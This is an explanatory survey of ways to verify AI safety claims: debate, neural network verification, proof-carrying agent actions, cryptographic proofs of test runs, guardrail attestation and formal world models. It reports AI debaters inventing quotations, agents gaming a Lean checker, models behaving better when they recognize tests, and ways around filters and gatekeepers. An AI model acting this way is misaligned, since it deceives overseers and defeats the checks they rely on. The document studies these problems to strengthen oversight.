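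But the critic also learned tricks. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge, so the researchers set a length limit. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads debaters to trick the judge unless something restricts them. They haven't yet shown that debate helps where correctness is a matter of judgment.

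In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate raised the judge's score on a standard accuracy measure by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no clear effect for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them.

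Elasky and colleagues also found that adding rebuttals to a single critique had no measurable benefit. In the network protocol, by contrast, every round halves the chance of error because the checker flips a new coin each time and carries out the check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the classical theory assumes a checker that carries out every check exactly. A human judge who misunderstands a subject will probably still misunderstand it in the next round, so a regulator shouldn't treat the number of rounds in a debate as a measure of its reliability.

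### A debate about biological uplift

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help toward a biological weapon, and a regulator has two AI systems, a prover and a critic, debate the claim. The critic points to a test in which the model explained to a volunteer why a routine laboratory procedure had failed. The prover replies that textbooks contain the same explanation. The critic answers that the textbooks list many possible causes, and the model picked the right one. The prover says the volunteer would have failed at the next step anyway, because that step takes hands-on practice.

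The only question left in the dispute is how much more often novices complete that step with the model's help than without it. Someone has to run an experiment, perhaps a trial with a harmless substitute, or ask an expert for an estimate, because more argument can't answer it.

Debates about software can end better, with a question whose answer the judge can look up. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, a coder and a reviewer argue about a large change to a program until they disagree only about which version of a library the company's servers use. Likewise, in the digit experiment, the debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip if the coin is never revealed, and the same is true of the laboratory result until someone does the experiment.

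The theory of doubly-efficient debate doesn't fill this gap. Its black box can include sensor readings and other observations as well as human judgments, but the theorem assumes that the judge can always get an answer from it. If the judge asks experts instead, the prover can win by correctly predicting their opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

The developer's claim covers every route, but even a good laboratory result would settle only the route that the critic raised. A critic that finds no problem may have searched badly.

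A critic that searches well creates a different risk, because the best way to show that a model can give dangerous help is to display that help. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. A regulator might have to keep the transcript secret, and outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's account of the result.

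### Debate in a safety case

Defenders of debate can reply that most of the effort goes into finding the decisive step. The example partly supports them, because the debate turned a vague claim about "meaningful help" into a question that a laboratory could answer by measurement, and it might save the regulator from paying for experiments that would settle nothing. The result from Elasky and colleagues suggests that a single good critique may be enough for this.

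They can also argue that debate supports a safety case indirectly, by training a system to be honest about what it knows. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, develop this argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
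2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It stays about as honest while in use.
4. Its work can tolerate some errors.

The experiments mainly test the first two claims and only partly support them, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study became better at winning partly by making things up. Buhl and colleagues present the case as a sketch and list open problems that researchers would have to solve before it could be convincing.

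The fourth claim is reasonable for research, because colleagues can repeat an important experiment before relying on it. It is much harder to defend for weapons. A model that handles 99.9 percent of dangerous requests correctly would still mishandle about ten out of 10,000, and nobody can take back an answer that has reached the wrong person.

Even a perfectly honest model may not know how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters that admit ignorance and can show that it is justified. For an uplift claim, such an admission may be the most useful outcome, because the regulator would then know which experiment to require before accepting the claim.

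## Certifying a model, its actions and the tests run on it

An uplift experiment is of little use to a regulator who can't tell whether the developer ran it on the right model and reported the real result. Running a test is a computation, so the result can carry a certificate, and so can a single action by an AI agent, such as a payment. The model itself is also a computation, but so far researchers can prove much less about a whole model than about one payment or test run.

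### Bounding a network's output

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. *Bound propagation* follows a whole range of inputs through those steps at once. Take a tiny network with one input x, one internal value h and one output y:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 1 − 3h

Suppose the claim is that y never falls below 0.4 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The proof has three steps:

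1. 2x − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. Taking the maximum with 0 removes the negative values, so h is between 0 and 0.2.
3. 3h is between 0 and 0.6, so y is between 0.4 and 1.

These steps cover every x in the range, and a checker can redo them in a moment.

Simple ranges don't capture how quantities vary together. Suppose the claim is that y + 3x is always at least 2. The ranges show only that y is at least 0.4 and 3x is at least 1.2, so the total is at least 1.6, which is too low to prove the claim. But y is lowest when x is 0.6, and 3x is lowest when x is 0.4, so they can't both be at their lowest at once. Better verifiers therefore bound each value by a line instead of a number. Here h is never more than x − 0.4, so y is at least 2.2 − 3x. That means y + 3x is at least 2.2, which proves the claim.

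If the lines are also too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Below x = 0.5, h is always 0, and above it h is exactly 2x − 1, so each half is easy to check. In a large network, each internal value that could fall on either side of its bend may double the number of cases, so 30 such values can produce more than a billion. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

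### The networks that verifiers handle

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, or weights. A few of them show what kinds of claim the tools try to prove:

| Network | Parameters | Claim |
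|---|---|---|
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000 to 262,000 | For stated sensor readings, the predicted lifetime stays in an expected range |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same if every color value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted settings break no physical limit by more than a tolerance |
| Street image generator | 500,000 to 68 million | The car in the image is about as far away as requested |
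| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The answer stays the same if someone alters certain pixels |

The tools can't necessarily prove every such claim about a network in this table. Some of the claims about VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are the most relevant to language models, which have the same basic design, but they are among the smallest networks here. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance of proving claims about them, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. A language model with 32 billion parameters is about 420,000 times as large as these transformers.

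The 2026 competition reused the VGGNet-16 and vision transformer benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. The main changes were to the rules and to the specification language, which now has a formal grammar and can express claims about several networks together.

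These tools must supply an input that causes any violation they report, but they don't have to supply a proof when they report that a claim holds, so a positive verdict is not yet a certificate. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, which encourages care but doesn't give outsiders a proof to check. One entrant, SobolBox, only samples inputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A regulator should ask for the bounds the tool used, in a form that a separate program can recheck.

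Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but processors round, so the network above might output 0.3999999 when x is 0.6. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026 because the old ones could accept both a proof of a claim and a counterexample to it. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. A developer can mostly avoid the problem by claiming slightly less than the proof shows, for example that y stays above 0.39.

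### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bound propagation works through a network's arithmetic without using any explanation of what that arithmetic is for. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on how often small one-layer transformers correctly pick the largest of several numbers.

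A brute-force proof that a network outputs the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, would run the network on all 16.8 million combinations. If the network pays the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can treat the attention and the copying separately. Comparing every pair of numbers takes only 4,096 cases. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better led to more efficient proofs, although they couldn't much shorten the part about what the attention copies.

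The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof must assume that the differences all add up in the worst direction. A hundred differences of up to 0.01 could total 1, though with random signs they would typically total about 0.1. These errors compound from one step to the next, a serious problem for models with dozens of layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, but that would give an estimate rather than a proof.

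Later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues continues this approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to grade explanations. A program takes the weights and a proposed explanation, and a better explanation lets the program prove a higher accuracy with less work. That may be the approach's most practical use. Even a proof of 99 percent accuracy wouldn't show which inputs make up the other 1 percent, and for a dangerous capability those could be the ones that matter.

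### Why "gives no harmful answer" has no formula

Besides the problem of size, the claim that a model gives no harmful answer doesn't specify which inputs it covers or which outputs count as harmful.

We can define exactly the set of images whose color values are all within 1/255 of those in an original photograph, but nobody has a similar definition of every way to reword a question. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have no adequate mathematical model of text and of changes that preserve its meaning. The paper still predicts that verifiers will eventually handle individual properties of models with billions of parameters, which is plausible for properties that someone can define exactly.

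Specifying which outputs are safe is no easier. "Yes, that dose is safe" can be helpful or deadly depending on the patient, who isn't part of the network's computation. A second network could grade the replies, but the proof would then cover only the grades, not whether the replies are safe.

### Proving one action at a time

An action such as a payment is much easier to describe than an answer, and checking it requires no proof about the model that chose it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend the idea of proof-carrying code to actions. Their agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passwords and is the agent's only way to affect the outside world. Suppose a family hires a travel company's agent and gives it a budget of €2,000:

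1. The family and the company agree on a formal contract. One clause says that the total in the Airlock's payment ledger never exceeds €2,000.
2. The agent asks to pay a hotel up to €900 and attaches a proof, written in Lean.
3. The Airlock works out what the proof has to show, using the contract and a description of what the payment tool can do. With an empty ledger, this comes down to 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000.
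4. Lean checks the proof against that statement. If the check fails, no payment happens and the agent gets an error message.
5. The Airlock enters €900 in the ledger. Only then does it ask the payment company for a virtual card with a €900 limit.

If the agent next asks to spend €1,200, it must prove that 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000. This is false, so no proof will pass, whatever the agent's motives. The agent could still book two more nights at €500 each. A fixed limit of €600 per night would also protect the budget, but it would have needlessly rejected the €900 night.

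For a limit this simple, the Airlock could compare the numbers itself. Proofs are more useful when an action has many possible consequences. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Suppose the budget is €100, the bill so far is €80, the jobs cost €2 a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The contract must then reserve €10 for the shutdown. Before starting another job, the agent must prove that the reserve will still be large enough, including while the job is starting.

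The Airlock writes the statement itself, as the host does in proof-carrying code, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents tried something similar by changing the notation in a system that accepts Lean proofs. The Airlock also requires a proof that its description of the tool covers the requested action, because the statement would be vacuous for any action outside the description.

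The order of the last step matters too. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, an agent could obtain two cards for €1,500 each while the ledger was still empty. With the entry made first, two inequalities hold for every payment:

amount charged ≤ card limit ≤ ledger entry

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is no more than the ledger total, which is at most €2,000. The Airlock's code keeps the ledger total within €2,000, but whether the charges stay within the ledger total depends on the payment company. If the company lets charges run 10 percent over a card's limit, the Airlock has to enter €990 in the ledger for a €900 card.

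Ciliberto and colleagues proved their general theorems in Lean but left practical evaluation to later work. They want future tests to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejected every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Other designs

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar gate for financial agents, in which a trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that it follows the firm's rules, which an AI system has translated into Lean. The proof shows compliance only with the translated rules. AI translations of ordinary language into Lean are often unfaithful, so the proof doesn't give the certainty about compliance that the paper claims.

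Gabbay's cryptographic certificates turn the policy into arithmetic, with 0 meaning "true" and any positive number meaning "false". "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². "And" becomes addition, since a sum of such numbers is 0 only if all of them are, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay only account 7 or account 12. The rule becomes:

(p − 7)² × (p − 12)² = 0

Paying account 12 gives 25 × 0 = 0, which is allowed, while paying account 9 gives 4 × 9 = 36, which isn't. A short cryptographic proof can show that the result is 0 without revealing the account number. The receiving system doesn't need to run a proof assistant, but it must trust the program that turned the policy into arithmetic. Gabbay outlines the approach but had not yet built a full version.

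Certificates can also accompany answers, as *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates with a tax computation. The AI system returns the amount owed with a proof, checked in Rocq, that the amount follows from the taxpayer's documents under the published rules. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user makes a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof and time, and records it in a ledger that nobody can edit later. An auditor can then establish what the user relied on and when.

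The "proof" in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) is a package of records, not an actual proof. The records show what an agent did, who approved it and what happened, which is useful after an accident. Wang also distinguishes systems that can stop an action from those that only log it, and a regulator should ask which kind a developer has.

### What the policy cannot see

The best measurement of this problem is in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026). In a test on a small set of files, a gate that used Lean to check each action blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions the researcher had inserted, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28 percent. The gate never blocked a legitimate deletion, but it missed its target of blocking 95 percent of unsafe actions because the written conditions didn't cover the remaining attacks. The developer could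 use the records to find and add the missing conditions, but that wouldn't help with attacks nobody had thought of.

A policy can be checked only against what is in the records. The tax proof is valid even if the taxpayer left out a second job, and Avni and colleagues explicitly exclude false inputs from what they guarantee. A budget clause that allows a hotel room also allows laboratory equipment at the same price. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause and still book the hotel for the wrong dates.

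Some clauses depend on judgment, such as one requiring that the family's hotel suit children. For these, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, whose rating counts as the truth. The agent then has to prove that the hotel has a rating of at least 7 on record. It can't ask again in the hope of a better rating, but a hotel owner could still write a description that misleads the expert into giving a high rating, and the proof would remain valid.

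The guarantee also fails if the agent has any route around the Airlock. An agent with its own internet connection can send an email without going through it. Even without its own connection, an agent whose model runs on another company's computers sends that company everything it reads. An agreement that both parties keep can still harm other people, since two criminals could use the same mechanism to enforce a deal.

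### Proving that a test took place

A developer that reports a test score makes a claim about a past computation. A certificate for that claim has to connect the score to a particular model. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the model's weights so that the developer can't swap them later. It then proves that each reply was computed from those weights, the question and an agreed source of randomness.

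Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is roughly 100,000 times faster per token, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the hardware and the way of grouping tokens differ.

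Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its reply total 4,096 tokens. By Solberg's figures, proving the whole test would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one processor. The proofs would fill about 140 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor core could check them in a little over five hours. Proving a safety test is therefore affordable, but proving every conversation with a popular chatbot would be expensive, because proving takes more than 40 times as long as running the model.

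Three details affect what such a proof is worth:

- **Rounding.** Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware, and one different word changes everything after it. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. When each version picks its most likely next token, the two agree 86.3 percent of the time. The proof is about the whole-number version, so the developer should either serve that version or show that the difference doesn't matter.
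- **Secrecy.** Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights and has handled a model with 400 billion parameters.
- **Complete replies.** According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply. This could matter a great deal in a safety test. If a model refuses a dangerous request in its first sentence and then answers it anyway, a developer could submit only the refusal. Sable's proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends.

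Methods that need less computation also check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a run, whereas an older system, zkLLM, takes 388 seconds to prove one. The newer method reveals only the values along a path through the network, so a single check can miss a change elsewhere. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves a network piece by piece, with a proof of under 4 kilobytes for each piece. However, its experiments used much smaller networks, and the attention steps become slow as networks grow.

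Researchers are also working on proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Those times are for one challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny amount compared with a model's training data.

Even a perfect proof of a test run doesn't rule out several problems. The developer may have run the test on 50 versions of the model and reported the safest. It may have trained the model on the test questions. The model may have recognized the test and behaved better than usual. A regulator can address the first two problems by choosing the questions only after the developer has published its commitment. The proof can't help with the third, because it shows only what the model did during the test.

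### Attestation and the guardrail experiment

Attestation is a faster way to show that a program ran, but readers have to trust the hardware. The program runs in a protected part of a processor, which computes a fingerprint of the code when it loads. The hardware then signs this fingerprint together with a fingerprint of the input and output. A reader checks the signature and whether the fingerprints match the published code and the input and output.

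*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware. The developer loads its model, and the auditor loads the questions and the scoring program. Neither has to show its material to the other, and anyone can check the signed result. Keeping the questions secret also prevents the developer from training on them. A prototype worked with Llama 3.1, an open model.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to show that an agent's replies had gone through a *guardrail*, a public filter that looks for unsafe content, while keeping the agent itself secret. They tested the check by changing a line of the filter's code ten times and altering the signed statement and the reply 100 times each, and it caught every change.

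Running in the protected hardware made the system about 34 percent slower on average. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and checking took 5. The computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the protected part needs a lot of memory. A company that serves many customers could easily afford this.

The filter was much less reliable than the attestation. It caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, so about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe messages would pass, each with a valid certificate that the filter had run. When it flagged content as unsafe, it was wrong 41 percent of the time. A dishonest developer could get even more unsafe content through by studying the public code and training its agent to write unsafe replies that the filter accepts. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

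One proposal is for users to insist on filters that experts consider the best available. This would help, and a regulator could go further by requiring the filter's error rate along with the attestation. That rate should be measured in tests where people try to get past the filter.

The methods differ most in what a reader has to trust:

| Method | What it covers | Time to produce | Time to check | What readers trust |
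|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cryptographic proof | Every token of a 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | A hash function and the checking program |
| Lightweight proof | One path through the network | About 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | A hash function, and that cheating would affect the path |
| Attestation of a guardrail | One filtered reply | About 98 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | The hardware, its signing keys and the cloud company |

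### When the prover can break the cryptography

Unlike a Lean proof, a cryptographic proof or signature is secure only while certain problems remain too hard for the prover. In Sable, for example, the checker should ask random questions. A live exchange for every proof would be inconvenient, so the prover computes the questions itself by applying a *hash function* to the proof so far. A hash function scrambles data into a short string that nobody should be able to predict or control. A cheating prover can keep trying until it gets questions it can answer. Solberg calculates that each attempt succeeds with a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰³. Even 2⁶⁰ attempts, more than a billion billion, would give a cheater a chance of only about 1 in 9 trillion. But this calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random. If a prover found a flaw that let it choose its questions, the bound would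 no longer hold.

Confidence in such assumptions can disappear quickly, as an AI system showed in July 2026. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

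The strength of a key is an exponent, so halving it would, for example, reduce an attack that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a large company could manage. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real signatures at risk. But if a chip maker had used a scheme with a similar flaw for attestation, anyone who could carry out the attack could sign a statement that any program had produced any result.

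The HAWK attack doesn't weaken Sable, which depends on a hash function and not on HAWK's mathematics, but it shows that years without a known attack are weaker evidence of security than they used to be. This is an unusual problem for AI regulation because the companies whose claims a regulator needs to check also have the best code-breaking systems. They can easily afford $100,000, and one of them could find an attack and keep it secret.

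A regulator can limit the damage by requiring each certificate to name the assumptions it depends on, and by being ready to replace a scheme quickly. Public timestamps, like those Avni and colleagues propose, would also help. If researchers break a scheme in 2028, a certificate from 2026 is still reasonable evidence, unless the developer already knew about the attack then.

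## Describing a real-world hazard formally

A certificate for a payment or a test run covers events that a computer records, but physical harm happens outside the computer. To prove that an AI system won't cause a fire or an epidemic, someone first has to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, and that description may be wrong.

### The case for proofs about physical harm

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for trying to describe hazards formally. They expect future AI systems to hack as well as the best human hackers and to find whatever weaknesses a design has. But even such a system can't prove a false theorem, so people could use it without trusting it if it had to prove that each action was safe.

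Tegmark and Omohundro's plan extends proof-carrying code to physical machines. A *provably compliant system* is any combination of hardware, software and social arrangements that provably meets a formal specification. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before a device acts. They apply these ideas to a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a Center for AI Safety paper, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. With provable contracts in place, the design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

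Checks in hardware would also apply to stolen or openly published models, which no company can monitor. Parts of the plan need no model of biology. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Specifying "safe for humans" is much harder. Their plan assumes that people can model physical and social systems precisely, and most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

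### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a proof would need. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

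Suppose an AI system cools a chemical store from 30 degrees to 10. In the world model, the temperature falls by one degree each minute with probability 2/3 and rises by one degree with probability 1/3. The specification is that the chance of reaching 50 degrees, where the chemicals could ignite, is at most one in a million. The certificate is a formula that gives every temperature T a score:

score = 2^(T − 50)

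1. At 50 degrees the score is 1.
2. Each minute the score doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. Since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, it stays the same on average.
3. At 30 degrees the score is 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the chance of reaching 50 degrees were higher than this, the average score would have to rise, because the score is 1 at 50 degrees and never negative. Step 2 rules this out.

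A score that never rises on average is called a supermartingale. Finding one for a real system can be very hard, but checking this one takes a line of arithmetic.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications on two separate scales, according to how much safety each approach would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | None |
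| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A panel of people judges safety |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some human concepts |
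| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The cooling example would be at level 3 on both scales if experts audited the model. A single system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

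Verifiers also differ in what they establish. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes those that prove something never happens, those that prove a limit on its probability, and those that produce an estimate guaranteed to become correct only with enough computation. A regulator should be wary of the last kind, because the estimate could still be badly wrong when the computation stops.

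### How far the model is from the world

The proof about the store shows only what happens in the model. Let d be the largest difference, for any event, between the probability in the model and the real probability. Harm is one such event, so:

real probability of harm ≤ probability of harm in the model + d

Suppose the engineers have proved that the risk in the model is at most one in a million, and they know the model is accurate to within d = 1 percent. The sum is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, so they can guarantee only that the real risk is at most about 1 percent. Proving a bound of one in a billion instead would lower the total by less than 0.000001, while halving d would lower it by 0.005.

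The real risk may or may not be far below 1 percent. If the real chance of a rise each minute is 0.45 instead of 1/3, the chance of reaching 50 degrees is about 1.8 percent, more than 18,000 times the proved figure.

No proof can supply d. It compares mathematics with a real building, so someone has to measure it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one cooling run in a million ends in a fire would take about three million runs without a fire, or over 800 years at ten runs a day. The engineers would then no longer need the proof, because the runs themselves would have shown that fires are that rare.

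They can measure the parts instead. A few hundred minutes of readings could show with good confidence that the chance of a rise is below 0.4, and the proof would turn this into a claim about whole runs. This is the real advantage of a world model. But the calculation assumes that the minutes are independent and that future minutes will resemble the measured ones. A heatwave could make both assumptions false.

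Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building uncertainty into the model. The engineers could let the chance of a rise vary from minute to minute and assume only that it never exceeds 0.4. With 1.5^(T − 50) as the score, the average score still never increases, since 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1. The proved risk is then 1.5⁻²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. This guarantee is weaker but holds for every building that satisfies the assumption. The engineers would still need evidence that this building does. If someone stacks boxes in front of the cooling vent, the temperature could rise every minute and reach 50 degrees in 20 minutes. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to this building.

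Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved in the model then holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps and 37 percent for 10,000.

### An old argument about computers

In 1960, an American early-warning radar station in Greenland reported a missile attack that turned out to be the moon rising. Brian Cantwell Smith used the incident in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to argue that a program can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification relies on a model of the world. Mathematicians can study how a program relates to a model, but Smith saw no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world.

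The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988). A proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is an abstract object. But a program running on a machine is a physical process, and Fetzer argued that only experience can show how it will behave. On this view, even Claude's no-crash proofs are about an imaginary processor rather than the physical one that runs the program.

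Fetzer was right, but for processors d is usually tiny, because manufacturers design chips to match a model and test them heavily. Omohundro likewise notes, in a comment on Ammann's post, that semiconductor engineers follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. Nobody designed the human body to match a model, so the gap is much larger for proofs about biological harm.

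### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Consider two claims about a synthesis machine:

- It makes nothing until a program has compared the order with the list, and it refuses every match.
- It makes nothing harmful.

The list, the matching rule and the machine's software are all mathematical objects, so a developer could prove the first claim. The second claim has no formal definition. It depends on what a sequence does in a living body and what the customer does with it.

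In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) measured part of the gap between these claims. They used AI to redesign known proteins of concern and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After updates, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to still work. Whether those versions would work is a prediction, since nobody made the proteins. A proof that the machine refuses every match would have been equally valid before and after the updates.

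In the same comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a list of permitted sequences instead of a list of dangerous ones. He writes that he and Tegmark assumed a biosafety board would choose the permitted sequences, and wanted a guarantee that a rogue AI system could not make anything else. He says they never meant for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A list of permitted sequences is a much better specification, because a redesigned version of a dangerous sequence would not be on it. But the board still has to judge what is safe, and every new sequence would have to wait for approval, which could slow research a great deal.

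Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for more than this in their 2023 paper. They wanted AI design tools to produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That is a guess, but it was a fair response to the paper.

Ammann suggests a middle course, a cautious test of whether a virus could enter human cells. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is too hard for now. A virus that passed could also still be harmful, for example by destroying crops.

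### The critics and the replies

Two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, prompted most of this debate. Ammann quotes and answers Dickson's objections. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, wants formal verification to be one method among many.

Dickson mainly objects that the guarantees apply to a simplified model rather than the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, for example, engineers had proved properties of the onboard software but not that the landing would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model just moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate. He would prefer people to spend the time studying the threats directly. Ammann replies that a model need not be exact if it is cautious enough. The critics are right that an empirical claim always remains, but it can be a modest one, as Ammann argues,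 such as that the chance of a rise never exceeds 0.4.

Dickson also argues that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. Ammann convincingly replies that only exact predictions need such data. The proof about the store, for example, holds for any starting temperature up to 30 degrees.

Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the system's behavior with the model, and a simple backup controller that takes over when they disagree. If the chance of a rise is at most 0.4, five rises in a row have a probability of about 1 percent, so the monitor could treat them as a sign that something has blocked the vent. The backup makes short guarantees useful, because the main system only has to stay in states from which the backup can recover. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if one had a real guarantee. This seems too harsh, since the guarantee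 holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks for that. But monitoring works only for harm that develops slowly enough to stop, so it would not help once a DNA order had shipped.

The two sides are partly discussing different papers when they disagree about whether proponents promise a failure rate of zero. Dickson says they do. Martinez Suñe, who works on the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, correctly points out that the 2024 paper allows specifications to include probabilities of harm. But Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that an AI system can't do what is provably impossible, which sounds much like a promise of zero failures if readers forget that the impossibility is in the model.

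There is less disagreement about neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds says even models with a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and propose checking the models' outputs instead, using a *gatekeeper*. This is a program that allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof, as the Airlock does for payments.

Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but people would then have to trust the hardware's maker, as they do with attestation.

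Hatfield-Dodds's best objection is that proponents talk about well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann accepts that the method doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on individual people's actions, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and software. Securing these would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, which is a good reason to fund the work, but it would do little against a system that harms people by talking to them.

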